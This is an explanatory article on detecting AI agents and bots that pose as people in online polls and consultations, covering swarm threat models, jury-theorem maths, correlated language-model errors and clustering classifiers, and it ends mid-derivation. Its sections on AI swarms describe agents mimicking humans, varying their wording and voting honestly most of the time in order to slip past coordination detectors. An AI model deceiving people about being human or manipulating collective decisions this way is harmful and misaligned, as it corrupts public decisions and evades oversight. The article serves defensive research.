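# Screening out AI agents that pose as people in online collective decisions: how the classifiers work and what their errors cost

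## What it means to screen participants for authenticity

Screening for authenticity means judging whether each participant in an online poll, ranking, consultation or discussion is giving their own view, and excluding from the count those who appear not to be. AI agents have made this harder. These are programs built on a language model that act online by themselves and can vote, comment and fill in forms much as a person would.

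An online collective decision is any procedure in which an organiser combines many participants' online submissions into one result. A poll produces a count. On Reddit, upvotes and downvotes help determine which posts readers see first. A ministry running a public consultation collects written answers to a proposal and reports how opinion divides. Some groups talk in a chat or forum before they vote. These procedures all treat each submission as the view of a separate person.

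The harm done when that assumption fails depends on the purpose of the vote. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury theorems*, distinguish votes meant to "track the truth" from votes meant to represent people's preferences fairly. If a question has a correct answer, the jury theorem shows that many mediocre judgements can combine into a very reliable majority, but only if the voters do not all make the same mistakes. A question of preference has no correct answer, but the organiser still reads the count as the number of people who want something. Fifty accounts run by one operator express at most one person's opinion, yet each account is counted as a separate person.

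When a discussion precedes the vote, false participants can distort the real votes as well as adding their own. Tanasoca argues in *Against Bot Democracy* that people who do not notice that a message is a repetition may weigh the same information twice when they form a judgement. Removing the false participants' votes afterwards corrects the count but does not undo their influence on the real votes.

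Interference of this kind can be very cheap. In April 2022, Jahn, Rendsvig and Stærk-Østergaard bought 100 Twitter likes for 3.85 US dollars (*Detecting Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior in Likes on Social Media*, 2023). The likes lifted a tweet to the top of the main feed for Danish politics and kept it there for several hours, even though it was clearly labelled as a test and came from an account with almost no followers or activity. Government consultations are also exposed. Bots generated 76% of the responses to a British consultation on a smokefree generation, according to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026).

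### Automated, coordinated or insincere

People use "inauthentic" to mean at least three things. A participant may be automated, with software operating the account. Several participants may be coordinated, acting on a shared cue. Or a participant may vote against their own judgement. Jahn and colleagues use the word in this last sense. Their authentic voter reports what they believe about the quality of a post, while an inauthentic voter, human or machine, acts on something else, such as who wrote it. This sense matters most to an organiser. A participant is then authentic if their vote or contribution expresses their own judgement, and inauthentic if it serves a hidden instruction or purpose instead.

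Each property can occur without the others. Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter*, point to online fandoms and activist groups, whose members coordinate closely and mean what they post. They also cite earlier studies that found little or no correlation between coordination and automation. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, suggest a harmless use of automation, in which openly disclosed AI tools might help people who lack time or do not speak the language well to take part. Jahn and colleagues add the "lone wolf", a person acting alone who downvotes a good post out of spite or upvotes a bad one out of sympathy.

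| Participant | Automated | Coordinated | Hidden purpose in place of own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People paid to upvote | no | yes | yes |
| Fans or activists campaigning for what they believe | no | yes | no |
| Disclosed AI assistant submitting its user's view | yes | no | no |
| Lone voter acting from spite | no | no | yes |
| Network of scripted bots | yes | yes | yes |

A classifier that detects automation will flag a disclosed AI assistant and pass a paid crowd, while one that detects coordination will flag activists and pass a spiteful voter. Both results are technically correct, but an organiser who treats everyone flagged as "fake" will exclude the wrong people. Developers therefore have to state which property their classifier detects.

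Platforms have changed what they count as inauthentic over time. Facebook introduced the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" in 2018 for groups that work together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024, *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*). Its 2019 definition required fake accounts to be central to the operation, which would leave out a paid crowd using its own real accounts. In 2021 it added a separate category for networks of mostly authentic users who organise to cause harm.

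The hidden purpose is also the hardest of the three properties to observe, because no record of behaviour shows what a person believes. Screening has to infer it from visible evidence, often the similarity between accounts. One data set in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) contains 1,140 coordinated bots and as many human accounts. Each bot may look normal on its own, but the bots can be detected by how similarly they post and interact. The same paper found that accounts in campaigns in Venezuela and Uganda differed less from ordinary accounts on some measures, and it notes that detection is especially difficult when a campaign employs real people. Even a clear finding of coordination doesn't establish whether the participants are sincere. Cinelli and colleagues describe only limited success in separating authentic from inauthentic coordination,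 and note that some researchers treat exceptional coordination as malicious.

### What AI agents changed

Older bots followed scripts, and they were fairly easy to find because they repeated the same messages on a schedule. In *Science* in January 2026, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues describe a different kind of operation, the malicious AI swarm. A swarm is a set of AI agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue a common objective while varying what they write, and adapt to the responses they get. The agents need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

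The article lists five advances behind this. Mimicry bears most directly on screening. Detectors of coordinated behaviour generally look for accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent, and agents can avoid that similarity by using local slang and posting at irregular hours. The other four advances concern reach and control. One operator could run thousands of personas that adapt locally and synchronise from time to time. Agents can map a social network to find receptive communities. They may test many versions of a message and spread the ones that work. They can also stay active around the clock for long periods, so an account can build up an ordinary-looking history before anyone uses it to influence a vote.

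Agents can disguise themselves by varying their wording without weakening the campaign, but to swing a result, enough of them have to vote the same way on the votes that matter. They can make this pattern harder to detect by voting honestly the rest of the time.

Much of the *Science* article is a forecast, and the team calls the harms to democracy "conditional claims". The observed evidence it reports is narrower: language models have shifted firmly held beliefs in laboratory settings, deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and pro-Kremlin websites have published duplicated articles that seem intended for web crawlers gathering AI training data. The article also includes a reason for caution about effects. In the Russian Internet Research Agency's human-run Twitter operation of 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers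 detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The University of British Columbia's press release *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026) called full-scale swarms theoretical.

In October, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, still found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They describe four levels of increasing autonomy, from people using AI to produce content, to synthetic personas under substantial human direction, to agents that adapt a campaign with less supervision, to swarms that revise their own intermediate goals. They expect operations that mix people and AI to arrive before autonomous ones. If they are right, many accounts will have a real owner who approves and posts text that a model wrote, and an organiser will learn little from a yes-or-no answer about whether a participant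 is automated.

### From recorded behaviour to a count

Screening methods use different data but follow much the same steps. The organiser first records participants' behaviour, which may be their votes, the text of their comments, or device data such as mouse movements and typing rhythm. Software turns each participant's record into features, which are numbers that can be compared across participants. An algorithm then groups participants with similar features or gives each participant a score. The groups or scores then need labels, because clustering shows that voters are similar but not why. A threshold sets how suspicious a participant must look to be classified as inauthentic. Finally, the organiser either excludes the suspicious votes from the count or gives them less weight.

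Cinelli and colleagues applied every step except the final count to tweets about the British general election of December 2019. They collected 11.3 million tweets from about 1.2 million users over one month and recorded which tweets each account had retweeted. Each account's features were a list of numbers, one per tweet, with obscure tweets weighted more heavily than popular ones because thousands of unconnected people will retweet a party leader, but few will keep choosing the same little-known posts by chance. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the lists for every pair of accounts, which is 0 if the accounts share no retweets and 1 if their weighted lists have identical proportions. They kept the 1% of links with the highest similarity and labelled every account on those links as coordinated.

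A threshold of this type flags some accounts even in an election without any manipulation, because there is always a most similar 1%. In such an election, these would probably be the keenest supporters of each party. This did little harm here because the study's purpose was to examine how coordinated accounts spread information. But an organiser who used the same rule to remove accounts from a poll would be assuming, without further evidence, that the coordinated accounts were also inauthentic.

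### The two kinds of error

A false positive occurs when the classifier labels an authentic participant inauthentic, so a real person loses their vote. A false negative occurs when it labels an inauthentic participant authentic, so a vote with a hidden purpose stays in the count. Jahn and colleagues want to keep both low because they regard false positives as a form of censorship and avoiding false negatives as a precaution against manipulation.

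The number of each kind of error depends on the quality of the classifier and on the base rate, the share of participants who are inauthentic. Suppose that 1,000 participants answer a poll, that the base rate is 10%, and that the classifier catches 80% of the inauthentic participants and wrongly flags 5% of the authentic ones.

| | Classified as inauthentic | Classified as authentic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
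| In fact inauthentic | 80 (correct) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| In fact authentic | 45 (false positives) | 855 (correct) | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Screening has cut the inauthentic share of the count from 10% to 2.3% (20 of 875). It has also excluded 45 real people, who make up 36% of everyone excluded.

In a poll with a base rate of 2%, the same classifier catches 16 of the 20 inauthentic participants and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 authentic ones, so about three quarters of those it excludes are real people. Yet its overall accuracy rises from 93.5% to 94.7%, and a classifier that excluded nobody would reach 98%. A single accuracy figure is therefore of little use to an organiser who does not also know the base rate and how many errors are of each kind.

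These numbers are invented. The organiser of a real poll could rarely fill in the table, because its rows require knowing for certain who is authentic (the ground truth).

### Selecting a jury

The proposal to treat a selected set of social media accounts as a jury, and to count only their votes, goes back to Galeazzi, Rendsvig and Slavkovik's *Improving Judgment Reliability in Social Networks via Jury Theorems* (2019). They interpreted "like" and "retweet" counters as implicit votes on quality, and argued that many such counters are poor guides because they allow the conditions that make crowds wise to be disrupted. They proposed searching a network for voters who are independent of one another, so that a jury theorem would apply and give a figure for the majority's reliability. Testing for independence takes a lot of computation, so they compared five procedures that need fewer tests but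 give up some reliability.

Their example of such a test is the chi-squared test, which compares how often each combination of votes occurred with how often it would occur if the voters were independent. Take two voters who each upvote 80% of good posts. Over 100 good posts, independence predicts that both will upvote 64 times, exactly one will do so 32 times, and neither will do so 4 times. Suppose instead that both upvote 78 posts, each alone upvotes 2, and neither upvotes the remaining 18. Each voter has still upvoted 80 posts, but they agree far more often than independence predicts. The test statistic is about 77, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. The test has to be run on posts of the same quality, because two honest and competent voters will often agree by both being right. The organiser must therefore already know which posts were good.

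The test is harder to use on larger groups. Two voters have four possible combinations of votes, and *n* voters have 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Jahn and colleagues point out that the test needs at least one observation of each, so ten voters would have to vote together at least 1,024 times, and thirty voters more than a billion times. Running fewer tests does not help, because each test needs this much data. Galeazzi and colleagues mention the G-test as an alternative, but it uses the same table of combinations.

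Independence is also an imperfect stand-in for authenticity. A test for it would pass the lone spiteful voter and might fail two friends who sincerely share a taste. Jahn and colleagues kept the idea of a jury but replaced the independence test with clustering, which groups participants by the similarity of their votes. They applied it to 500 rounds of voting by up to 1,000 simulated participants.

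## How a block of coordinated votes overturns a majority

How much a group gains from screening depends on how badly the inauthentic votes would distort the result if they were counted. The starting point is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 about groups that choose by majority between two answers, one of them correct. The theorem assumes that every voter has the same probability of choosing the correct answer, called competence, and that this probability is above one half. It also assumes that the voters are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by another any more likely. If both assumptions hold, the majority's probability of being right rises toward 1 as the group grows.

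*Jury theorems* compares such voters to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. Any single toss can go wrong, but over many tosses the share of correct ones settles close to the coin's bias. Three voters with a competence of 0.8 reach a correct majority 89.6% of the time, because all three are right with probability 0.512 and exactly two with probability 0.384. Five such voters reach a correct majority 94.2% of the time, and 25 do so 99.96% of the time. Less competent voters need a larger group to be as reliable. With a competence of 0.6, the majority of 25 voters is right only 85% of the time.

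For the majority of 25 people to be wrong, at least 13 have to make a mistake on the same question. The expected number is five, and independent mistakes rarely reach 13, but someone who controls a block of accounts can have them all vote for the same wrong answer.

### How large the block has to be

Suppose that *A* authentic voters with competence *p* share a vote with *M* coordinated accounts that all choose the wrong answer. On average, *Ap* authentic voters are right. The other *A*(1 − *p*) are honestly mistaken, and their votes add to the block's. The majority can be expected to be right only if

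*Ap* > *A*(1 − *p*) + *M*, which simplifies to *A*(2*p* − 1) > *M*.

The left-hand side is the correct answer's lead among the authentic voters alone. At a competence of 0.8, this lead is 60 votes for every 100 voters. The table applies the condition to a block of 100.

| Authentic voters | Expected correct votes | Expected wrong votes, including the block | Lead of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
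| 100 | 80 | 120 | −40 |
| 125 | 100 | 125 | −25 |
| 225 | 180 | 145 | +35 |

The break-even point is about 167 authentic voters, where the result is close to a coin toss. Further from that point, chance matters little. With 225 authentic voters, the expected number of correct votes is 180, with a standard deviation of 6. The block wins only if that number is 162 or fewer, which happens well under 1% of the time. With 125 authentic voters, the block almost always wins. With 100, the correct answer cannot win, because even if every authentic voter is correct, the vote is tied.

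The condition also gives the largest share of all votes that a block can hold without being expected to win, which is (2*p* − 1)/(2*p*). This is 37.5% at a competence of 0.8, 23% at 0.65 and 9% at 0.55. Difficult questions are therefore much easier to manipulate than easy ones, and an organiser cannot tell from the base rate alone whether a result is safe. To withstand a block twice as large, the organiser needs twice as many authentic voters. The block's operator may find it easier to add votes than the organiser does, given how cheaply Jahn and colleagues bought Twitter likes.

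### The voters in the 2023 simulation

Jahn and colleagues tested screening on simulated votes because they needed to know for certain which votes were authentic. In each round, every voter upvotes or downvotes one imaginary post, which has a 75% chance of being high quality and is otherwise low quality. The majority is correct if it upvotes a high-quality post or downvotes a low-quality one, and a tie counts as an upvote. Majority correctness is the share of rounds in which the majority is correct.

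The authentic voters satisfy Condorcet's assumptions almost exactly. In each round, the program gives every voter a random competence between 0.65 and 0.95, which is the probability that the voter's "belief" about the post matches its true quality. Authentic voters vote according to their beliefs. Their average competence is 0.8, so the calculations above apply to them. The researchers chose this fairly high range so that even small groups would be right nearly all the time, and they note that any range above one half would give similar results with a different number of voters.

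The inauthentic voters respond to a cue unrelated to quality, such as the viewpoint a post expresses or a tag set by whoever runs the accounts. The three main types are these:

| Type | Cue | Vote when the cue is present | Vote when it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | shared by all boosters | upvotes, whatever the quality | as it believes |
| Distorter | shared by all distorters | upvotes even if it believes the post is bad | as it believes |
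| Lone wolf | private to each voter | upvotes even if it believes the post is bad | as it believes |

In these versions, boosters and distorters cast identical votes once their cue appears. They differ more in the other versions, which the researchers added to make classification harder. Each type also has a version that downvotes on cue and one that works in both directions, making nine inauthentic types in all. A two-way booster ignores quality and votes only on the cue. A two-way distorter votes against its belief whenever the cue is present, so it tends to bury good posts and promote bad ones.

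All of these voters follow simple rules and are not language models. They do not read posts, talk to one another or change their tactics when someone starts removing accounts. The simulation can therefore show what a block of votes does to a count and whether a classifier can find the block, but not how an adaptive AI agent would respond to screening.

The researchers ran the simulation at three noise levels, which set how often the inauthentic voters act on their cue. At low noise, the boosters' cue is present in 75% of rounds, while the distorters' cue and each lone wolf's private cue are each present in 90%. Every cue has a 50% chance of being present at medium noise and a 10% chance at high noise. Higher noise makes inauthentic voters harder for the classifier to detect because they vote honestly more often and so look more like everyone else.

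### Majority correctness before screening

In the main comparisons, 100 authentic voters face 100 inauthentic voters of one type. By themselves, the authentic voters are almost never wrong as a group. With boosters or distorters in the count, majority correctness falls as follows:

| Noise level | With 100 boosters | With 100 distorters |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 81.1% | 77.4% |
| Medium | 87.5% | 87.6% |
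| High | 97.6% | 97.6% |

A short calculation reproduces these figures. When a post is good, the block's upvotes only add to a correct majority. When a post is bad and the cue is present, the block's 100 upvotes and about 20 mistaken upvotes from honest voters outnumber the roughly 80 correct downvotes. Since a quarter of posts are bad, the probability that the majority is correct is 1 minus a quarter of the cue's probability. For boosters this gives 81.25%, 87.5% and 97.5%.

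In the rounds where the cue is present, majority correctness at high noise is 77%, about what one would expect if every bad post got through. Jahn and colleagues regard the effect at high noise as negligible. It is negligible when averaged over all rounds, but the block votes honestly in nine rounds out of ten. An organiser should therefore worry more about the votes that someone has a reason to manipulate than about the average.

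Larger groups of authentic voters behaved as the condition predicts. In rounds with the cue present, the majority was still right 75% of the time with 125 authentic voters, and 100% of the time by 225. When the researchers instead set 100 authentic voters against 900 inauthentic ones, 100 from each of nine types, the majority at low noise was right 66% of the time, below the 75% they would have got by calling every post good without a vote.

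Lone wolves usually do much less damage than distorters because they don't act together. At medium noise, both types act on their cue half the time, so over many rounds they cast about the same number of dishonest votes. The distorters all receive the cue together, so they put 100 false upvotes on half of the bad posts and none on the rest. The lone wolves' cues are independent, so only about 50 of them act on any one post. If the post is bad, those 50 upvote it, as do about 10 of the other lone wolves and 20 authentic voters by mistake. That makes 80 upvotes against 120 downvotes, and the majority is still right. At high noise, the expected count is 48 against 152.

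This protection disappears if lone wolves act dishonestly often enough. At low noise, about 92 of the 100 will upvote a bad post, and with 20 mistaken authentic votes they form a wrong majority of 112 to 88. With 100 authentic voters, the two sides tie when the cue probability is 75%. Lone wolves at low noise are therefore nearly as harmful as a coordinated block, though it takes only about 140 authentic voters to match them and 167 to match the block. Coordination concentrates wrong votes on the same question, but wrong votes can also coincide without it.

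### Why AI agents can form a block without a coordinator

Voters who never communicate can still make the same mistakes. *Jury theorems* attributes this to common causes, such as shared evidence, shared concepts or the same distracting conditions. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but a misleading newspaper report can still influence all of them. AI agents that run on the same language model have far more in common than voters who read the same newspaper. They have the same training and parameters, so a question that misleads one will often mislead the rest.

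Suppose 100 people who each answer 80% of questions correctly are joined by 100 AI agents. The agents are copies of one model that also answers 80% of questions correctly, and they vote honestly. If the copies always agree and their mistakes are unrelated to the people's, then on one question in five all 100 agents are wrong, and the wrong answer wins by about 120 votes to 80. The people alone would almost always have been right, but the combined group is right only about 80% of the time. This happens even though the agents are as competent as the people and have no hidden instructions. They could even be disclosed assistants, each working for a different user.

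Real copies do not agree quite so perfectly. A standard way to measure how much information correlated voters provide is the effective number of votes:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of voters and *r* is the average correlation between two voters' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the formula from how much the share of correct votes varies by chance. With *n* independent voters, the variance of that share is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Correlation multiplies this variance by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, because errors that occur together don't cancel out. The effective number of votes is the number of independent voters that would produce the same variance.

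When the correlation *r* between agents' votes is 0.4, 100 agents amount to about 2.5 effective votes, and so do 1,000. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) points out that the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, however many voters there are. Even a correlation of 0.05 reduces 100 votes to about 17 effective votes.

The effective number is only a rough guide to whether the majority will be right. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses a bell-curve approximation to estimate majority correctness from the effective number, which gives about 88% for 100 agents with a competence of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.4. But the majority's accuracy also depends on how the correlation arises. In an example based on *The Phases of Hierarchy*, all agents copy one common answer in 40% of votes and judge independently in the rest. The correlation is again 0.4, but the majority is right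 in 80% of the copied votes and nearly all of the others, or 92% overall.

### How strongly language models' errors are correlated

Copies of a single model come close to the extreme case in which all their votes count as one. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) draws on 2.51 million answers from 15 open models to questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. The errors of two copies of the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 copies counted as 1.10 effective votes. Combining the answers of 30 copies gave a median error only 1.7% lower than that of a single copy. If their errors had been unbiased and independent on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

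On any given question, the copies' answers scattered independently around the model's usual answer, which was often wrong, and adding more copies only reproduced that answer more precisely. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, altered the team's error by about 1% at most. Letting the copies debate made their answers 93% less spread out but left the shared error almost unchanged. In a discussion before a vote, such agents could therefore appear to reach a well-considered consensus that is no more accurate than their first answers.

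These were fairly small models, and they gave numbers instead of votes. Li and Hai (2026) studied yes-or-no decisions in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, using 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. They estimated a "latent" correlation, which is the correlation in the underlying tendency to approve or reject before it becomes a vote. It cannot be used in the formula for effective votes, but it can be interpreted in a similar way. When they asked the same model repeatedly, the median latent correlation was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84. A majority of three answers from one model was hardly better than a single answer.

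Using different models helps less than one might expect. Li and Hai found an average latent correlation of about 0.6 between open models from different families. In their mathematical model, if agents with that correlation are each right 80% of the time, the majority of even an infinitely large group is wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one agent alone. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models amounted to 2.18 effective votes, and adding more similar models could raise that only to about 2.6. The majority was right on 72% of items, whereas independent voters with the same individual error patterns would have been right on about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than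 one expected if their errors were independent. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer, so some of these shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

Other researchers have found the same pattern on questions with firmer answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a figure of 87% on a Colombian law benchmark. A majority vote of 15 models there was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

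AI agents can make the same errors because they rely on the same evidence, as well as because they share training. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), three agents built on different models voted on how real-world events had turned out. Their errors had correlations of 0.53 to 0.69, so their three votes were worth about 1.4 independent votes. When they failed together, it was typically because the evidence they had retrieved was ambiguous, incomplete or misleading. AI agents that look up the same web pages before answering a poll would have the same problem, and anyone able to plant a misleading page could sway many of them at once.

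Average correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often many models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that on open-ended mathematics, coding and science questions, all the models were wrong together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the pairwise correlations implied. In those cases, honest AI agents would vote as a block.

Better models will make fewer mistakes, but there is little reason to expect the remaining ones to be independent. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when the models came from different companies and had different architectures. The direct evidence so far comes only from benchmark questions with known answers, so it does not show how similarly AI agents would vote on questions of preference, or if each agent had its own persona and instructions.

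People's votes are not fully independent either. On Kohli's three data sets, the effective number of votes was 4.0 to 5.8 for human annotators and 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. Real authentic voters will therefore sometimes make correlated errors, unlike the simulated ones.

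## Grouping participants by how they vote

A block of accounts has to vote the same way to swing a result, and this leaves a pattern in the voting record. Jahn and colleagues search for that pattern using only upvotes and downvotes, not account age, timing or text. Their method compares every pair of voters, plots each voter as a point in two dimensions, and groups the points that lie close together.

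### Measuring how similarly two people vote

The method starts with a table of votes, where an upvote is 1 and a downvote is −1. A small example with two people, two bots and eight posts is enough to show the steps.

| | Post 1 | Post 2 | Post 3 | Post 4 | Post 5 | Post 6 | Post 7 | Post 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
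| Bot 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Bot 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The next step is to calculate the correlation between every pair of voters. Here it applies to their votes instead of their errors, and it can fall to −1 if two people always vote in opposite ways. For voters *i* and *j* the formula is

*r*<sub>ij</sub> = Σ(*x*<sub>i</sub> − *x̄*<sub>i</sub>)(*x*<sub>j</sub> − *x̄*<sub>j</sub>) / √[Σ(*x*<sub>i</sub> − *x̄*<sub>i</sub>)² × Σ(*x*<sub>j</sub> − *x̄*<sub>j</sub>)²]

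Here *x*<sub>i</sub> is voter *i*'s vote on a post, *x̄*<sub>i</sub> is that voter's average vote, and each sum runs over all the posts. Subtracting the averages keeps two people from looking similar only because both upvote nearly everything.

In the example, everyone upvotes exactly four posts, so the formula reduces to the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by eight. Ana and Ben agree on six posts and disagree on two, which gives 0.5. The bots have a correlation of 1 with each other. Each person agrees with each bot on four of the eight posts, which gives 0.

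The formula gives no result for an account that casts the same vote every time, because its votes never differ from their average and the calculation divides by zero. An organiser would have to handle such accounts separately.

### Turning correlations into a plot

With 1,000 voters there are 499,500 pairs, far too many to inspect. Singular value decomposition summarises them. It breaks a table of numbers down into simple patterns, ordered from the strongest to the weakest. Each pattern gives every voter a weight. To find how much a pattern contributes to the correlation between two voters, multiply their two weights together and then multiply by the pattern's strength. The contributions of all the patterns add up to the correlation itself:

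*r*<sub>ij</sub> = *d*<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>i1</sub>*u*<sub>j1</sub> + *d*<sub>2</sub>*u*<sub>i2</sub>*u*<sub>j2</sub> + …

In this formula, *d*<sub>1</sub> is the strength of the first pattern and *u*<sub>i1</sub> is voter *i*'s weight in it. The formula for the whole table is **X** = **UDV**<sup>T</sup>, where **X** is the table of correlations, **U** holds the weights, and **D** holds the strengths, known as singular values. **V** holds the same weights as **U** because Ana's correlation with Ben is the same as Ben's with Ana.

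The strongest pattern in the example has a strength of 2 and gives each bot a weight of 0.71 and each person a weight of 0. The second has a strength of 1.5 and gives each person a weight of 0.71 and each bot a weight of 0. Jahn and colleagues keep only the first two patterns and place each voter at the point (*d*<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>i1</sub>, *d*<sub>2</sub>*u*<sub>i2</sub>). Both bots are therefore at (1.41, 0), and Ana and Ben are both at (0, 1.06). The bots and the people are separated on the plot even though the calculation did not use any information about which voters were bots.

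Discarding the weaker patterns loses some detail. The first two patterns alone give a correlation of 0.75 between Ana and Ben instead of the true 0.5, so the plot shows them as identical although they disagreed on two posts. In a population with many types of voter, two different types can appear at the same point. The researchers note that the method can use more dimensions when the votes are less revealing.

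### K-means

A person could circle the groups on a clear plot by eye, but software needs a rule. K-means looks for *k* centres that make the total squared distance between the points and their centres as small as possible:

*W*<sub>k</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> Σ<sub>i in group j</sub> ‖*z*<sub>i</sub> − *m*<sub>j</sub>‖²

Here *z*<sub>i</sub> is the position of voter *i* and *m*<sub>j</sub> is the centre of group *j*. The algorithm starts with *k* provisional centres, then repeatedly assigns each voter to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average position of the voters assigned to it. Neither step can increase the total, so the process eventually stops. It may stop at a poor solution, so analysts usually run it from several starting positions and keep the best result.

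The user still has to choose *k*. The total distance alone is no guide, because it generally falls with every extra centre and reaches zero when each voter has their own. The gap statistic compares the total with what the same procedure achieves on random points that have no groups:

Gap(*k*) = average of log *W*<sub>k</sub> for random points − log *W*<sub>k</sub> for the real points

A large gap means *k* centres fit the voters much better than they fit structureless data. The usual rule is to take the smallest *k* whose gap is no more than one standard error below the gap for *k* + 1.

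Jahn and colleagues considered values of *k*, the number of groups, from 2 to 20. Their procedure therefore splits the voters into at least two groups even if all of them are authentic, so a second group is not evidence of manipulation.

### Gaussian mixture models

A Gaussian mixture model treats the points as if they came from several bell-shaped distributions, one for each group. The groups can differ in size, spread and direction, so one may be a tight ball and another a long, thin ellipse. The density of points at position *z* is

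*f*(*z*) = Σ<sub>j</sub> π<sub>j</sub> *N*(*z*; μ<sub>j</sub>, Σ<sub>j</sub>)

where π<sub>j</sub> is group *j*'s share of all voters, μ<sub>j</sub> is its centre, Σ<sub>j</sub> (its covariance matrix) describes its shape, and *N* is the bell-shaped curve.

To estimate these quantities, one would like to know who belongs to which group, but to work out who belongs where, one needs the quantities. Expectation-maximisation gets around this by starting with a guess and alternating between two steps. In the expectation step, it calculates the probability that voter *i* belongs to group *j*:

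γ<sub>ij</sub> = π<sub>j</sub> *N*(*z*<sub>i</sub>; μ<sub>j</sub>, Σ<sub>j</sub>) / Σ<sub>l</sub> π<sub>l</sub> *N*(*z*<sub>i</sub>; μ<sub>l</sub>, Σ<sub>l</sub>)

In the maximisation step, it recalculates each group's share, centre and shape, weighting each voter by these probabilities, so a voter with a 70% probability of belonging to a group counts as 0.7 of a member. The fit never gets worse from one round to the next, and the algorithm stops when the fit barely improves.

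To choose the number of groups, the researchers used the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit but charges for complexity:

BIC = 2 log *L* − *m* log *n*

*L* is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model, *m* is the number of quantities the model had to estimate, and *n* is the number of voters. In this form, the best model has the highest score. On a two-dimensional plot, each extra group of unrestricted shape adds six quantities: two for its centre, three for its shape and one for its share of the voters. With 200 voters, an extra group has to raise the log-likelihood by about 16 to improve the score.

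K-means assigns each voter fully to one group, however close they are to the border (hard assignment). The mixture model gives each voter a probability of belonging to each group (soft assignment). These probabilities show which cases are doubtful, and an organiser could use them to give those votes less weight. Jahn and colleagues instead place each voter in a single group and then label whole groups as authentic or inauthentic.

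### Why the shape of a group matters

People with varied tastes tend to spread out on the plot, while bots that follow the same rule lie close together. K-means handles this badly. Suppose, in one dimension, that people's positions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and that an equal number of bots have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.3.

| Rule | People flagged as bots | Bots missed |
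|---|---|---|
| Nearer of the two true means | 22.7% | almost none |
| K-means, run until it stops | 33.6% | almost none |
| Gaussian mixture with the correct parameters | 9.5% | 1.5% |

If the software assigns each voter to the nearer true mean, the border lies at 1.5, and 22.7% of people are above it. K-means misclassifies even more people because it has to estimate the centres from the data. Once it has assigned the people above 1.5 to the bots, the average of the remaining people falls below 0. This moves the border left, so more people are assigned to the bots and the border moves further left. It stops at 0.85, with the centres at about −1.1 and 2.8.

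The mixture model accounts for the bots' narrow spread. It flags only voters between 2.32 and 3.82, where bots outnumber people. Someone at 5 is closer to the bots' mean than to the people's, but the model classifies them as a person because a bot would almost never be so far from 3. The model also estimates the probability that a voter is a bot, which rises from 4% at a position of 2 to 78% at 2.5 and 95% at 3.

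The mixture model's advantage depends on the groups being roughly bell-shaped. If the people form a crescent or two political camps, the model may need several bell curves to cover them, and a later step then has to label all of those curves as authentic voters. No rule can correctly separate out people whose votes place them in the middle of the bots.

### How hiding weakens the signal

The boosters in the 2023 simulation resemble authentic voters more closely the less often they act on their shared cue. The simulation's settings are simple enough that the size of this effect can be calculated.

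Authentic voters' votes already correlate because the voters are all trying to judge the same quality. With an average competence of 0.8, their average vote is 0.6 on good posts and −0.6 on bad ones. Since three quarters of posts are good, the overall average is 0.3 and the variance is 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. The product of two authentic votes averages 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 on either kind of post, so their correlation is (0.36 − 0.09) / 0.91, or about 0.30.

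Let *q* be the probability that the boosters' cue is present. A booster's average vote is then *b* = *q* + 0.3(1 − *q*). Two boosters always agree when the cue is present and otherwise behave like authentic voters, which gives

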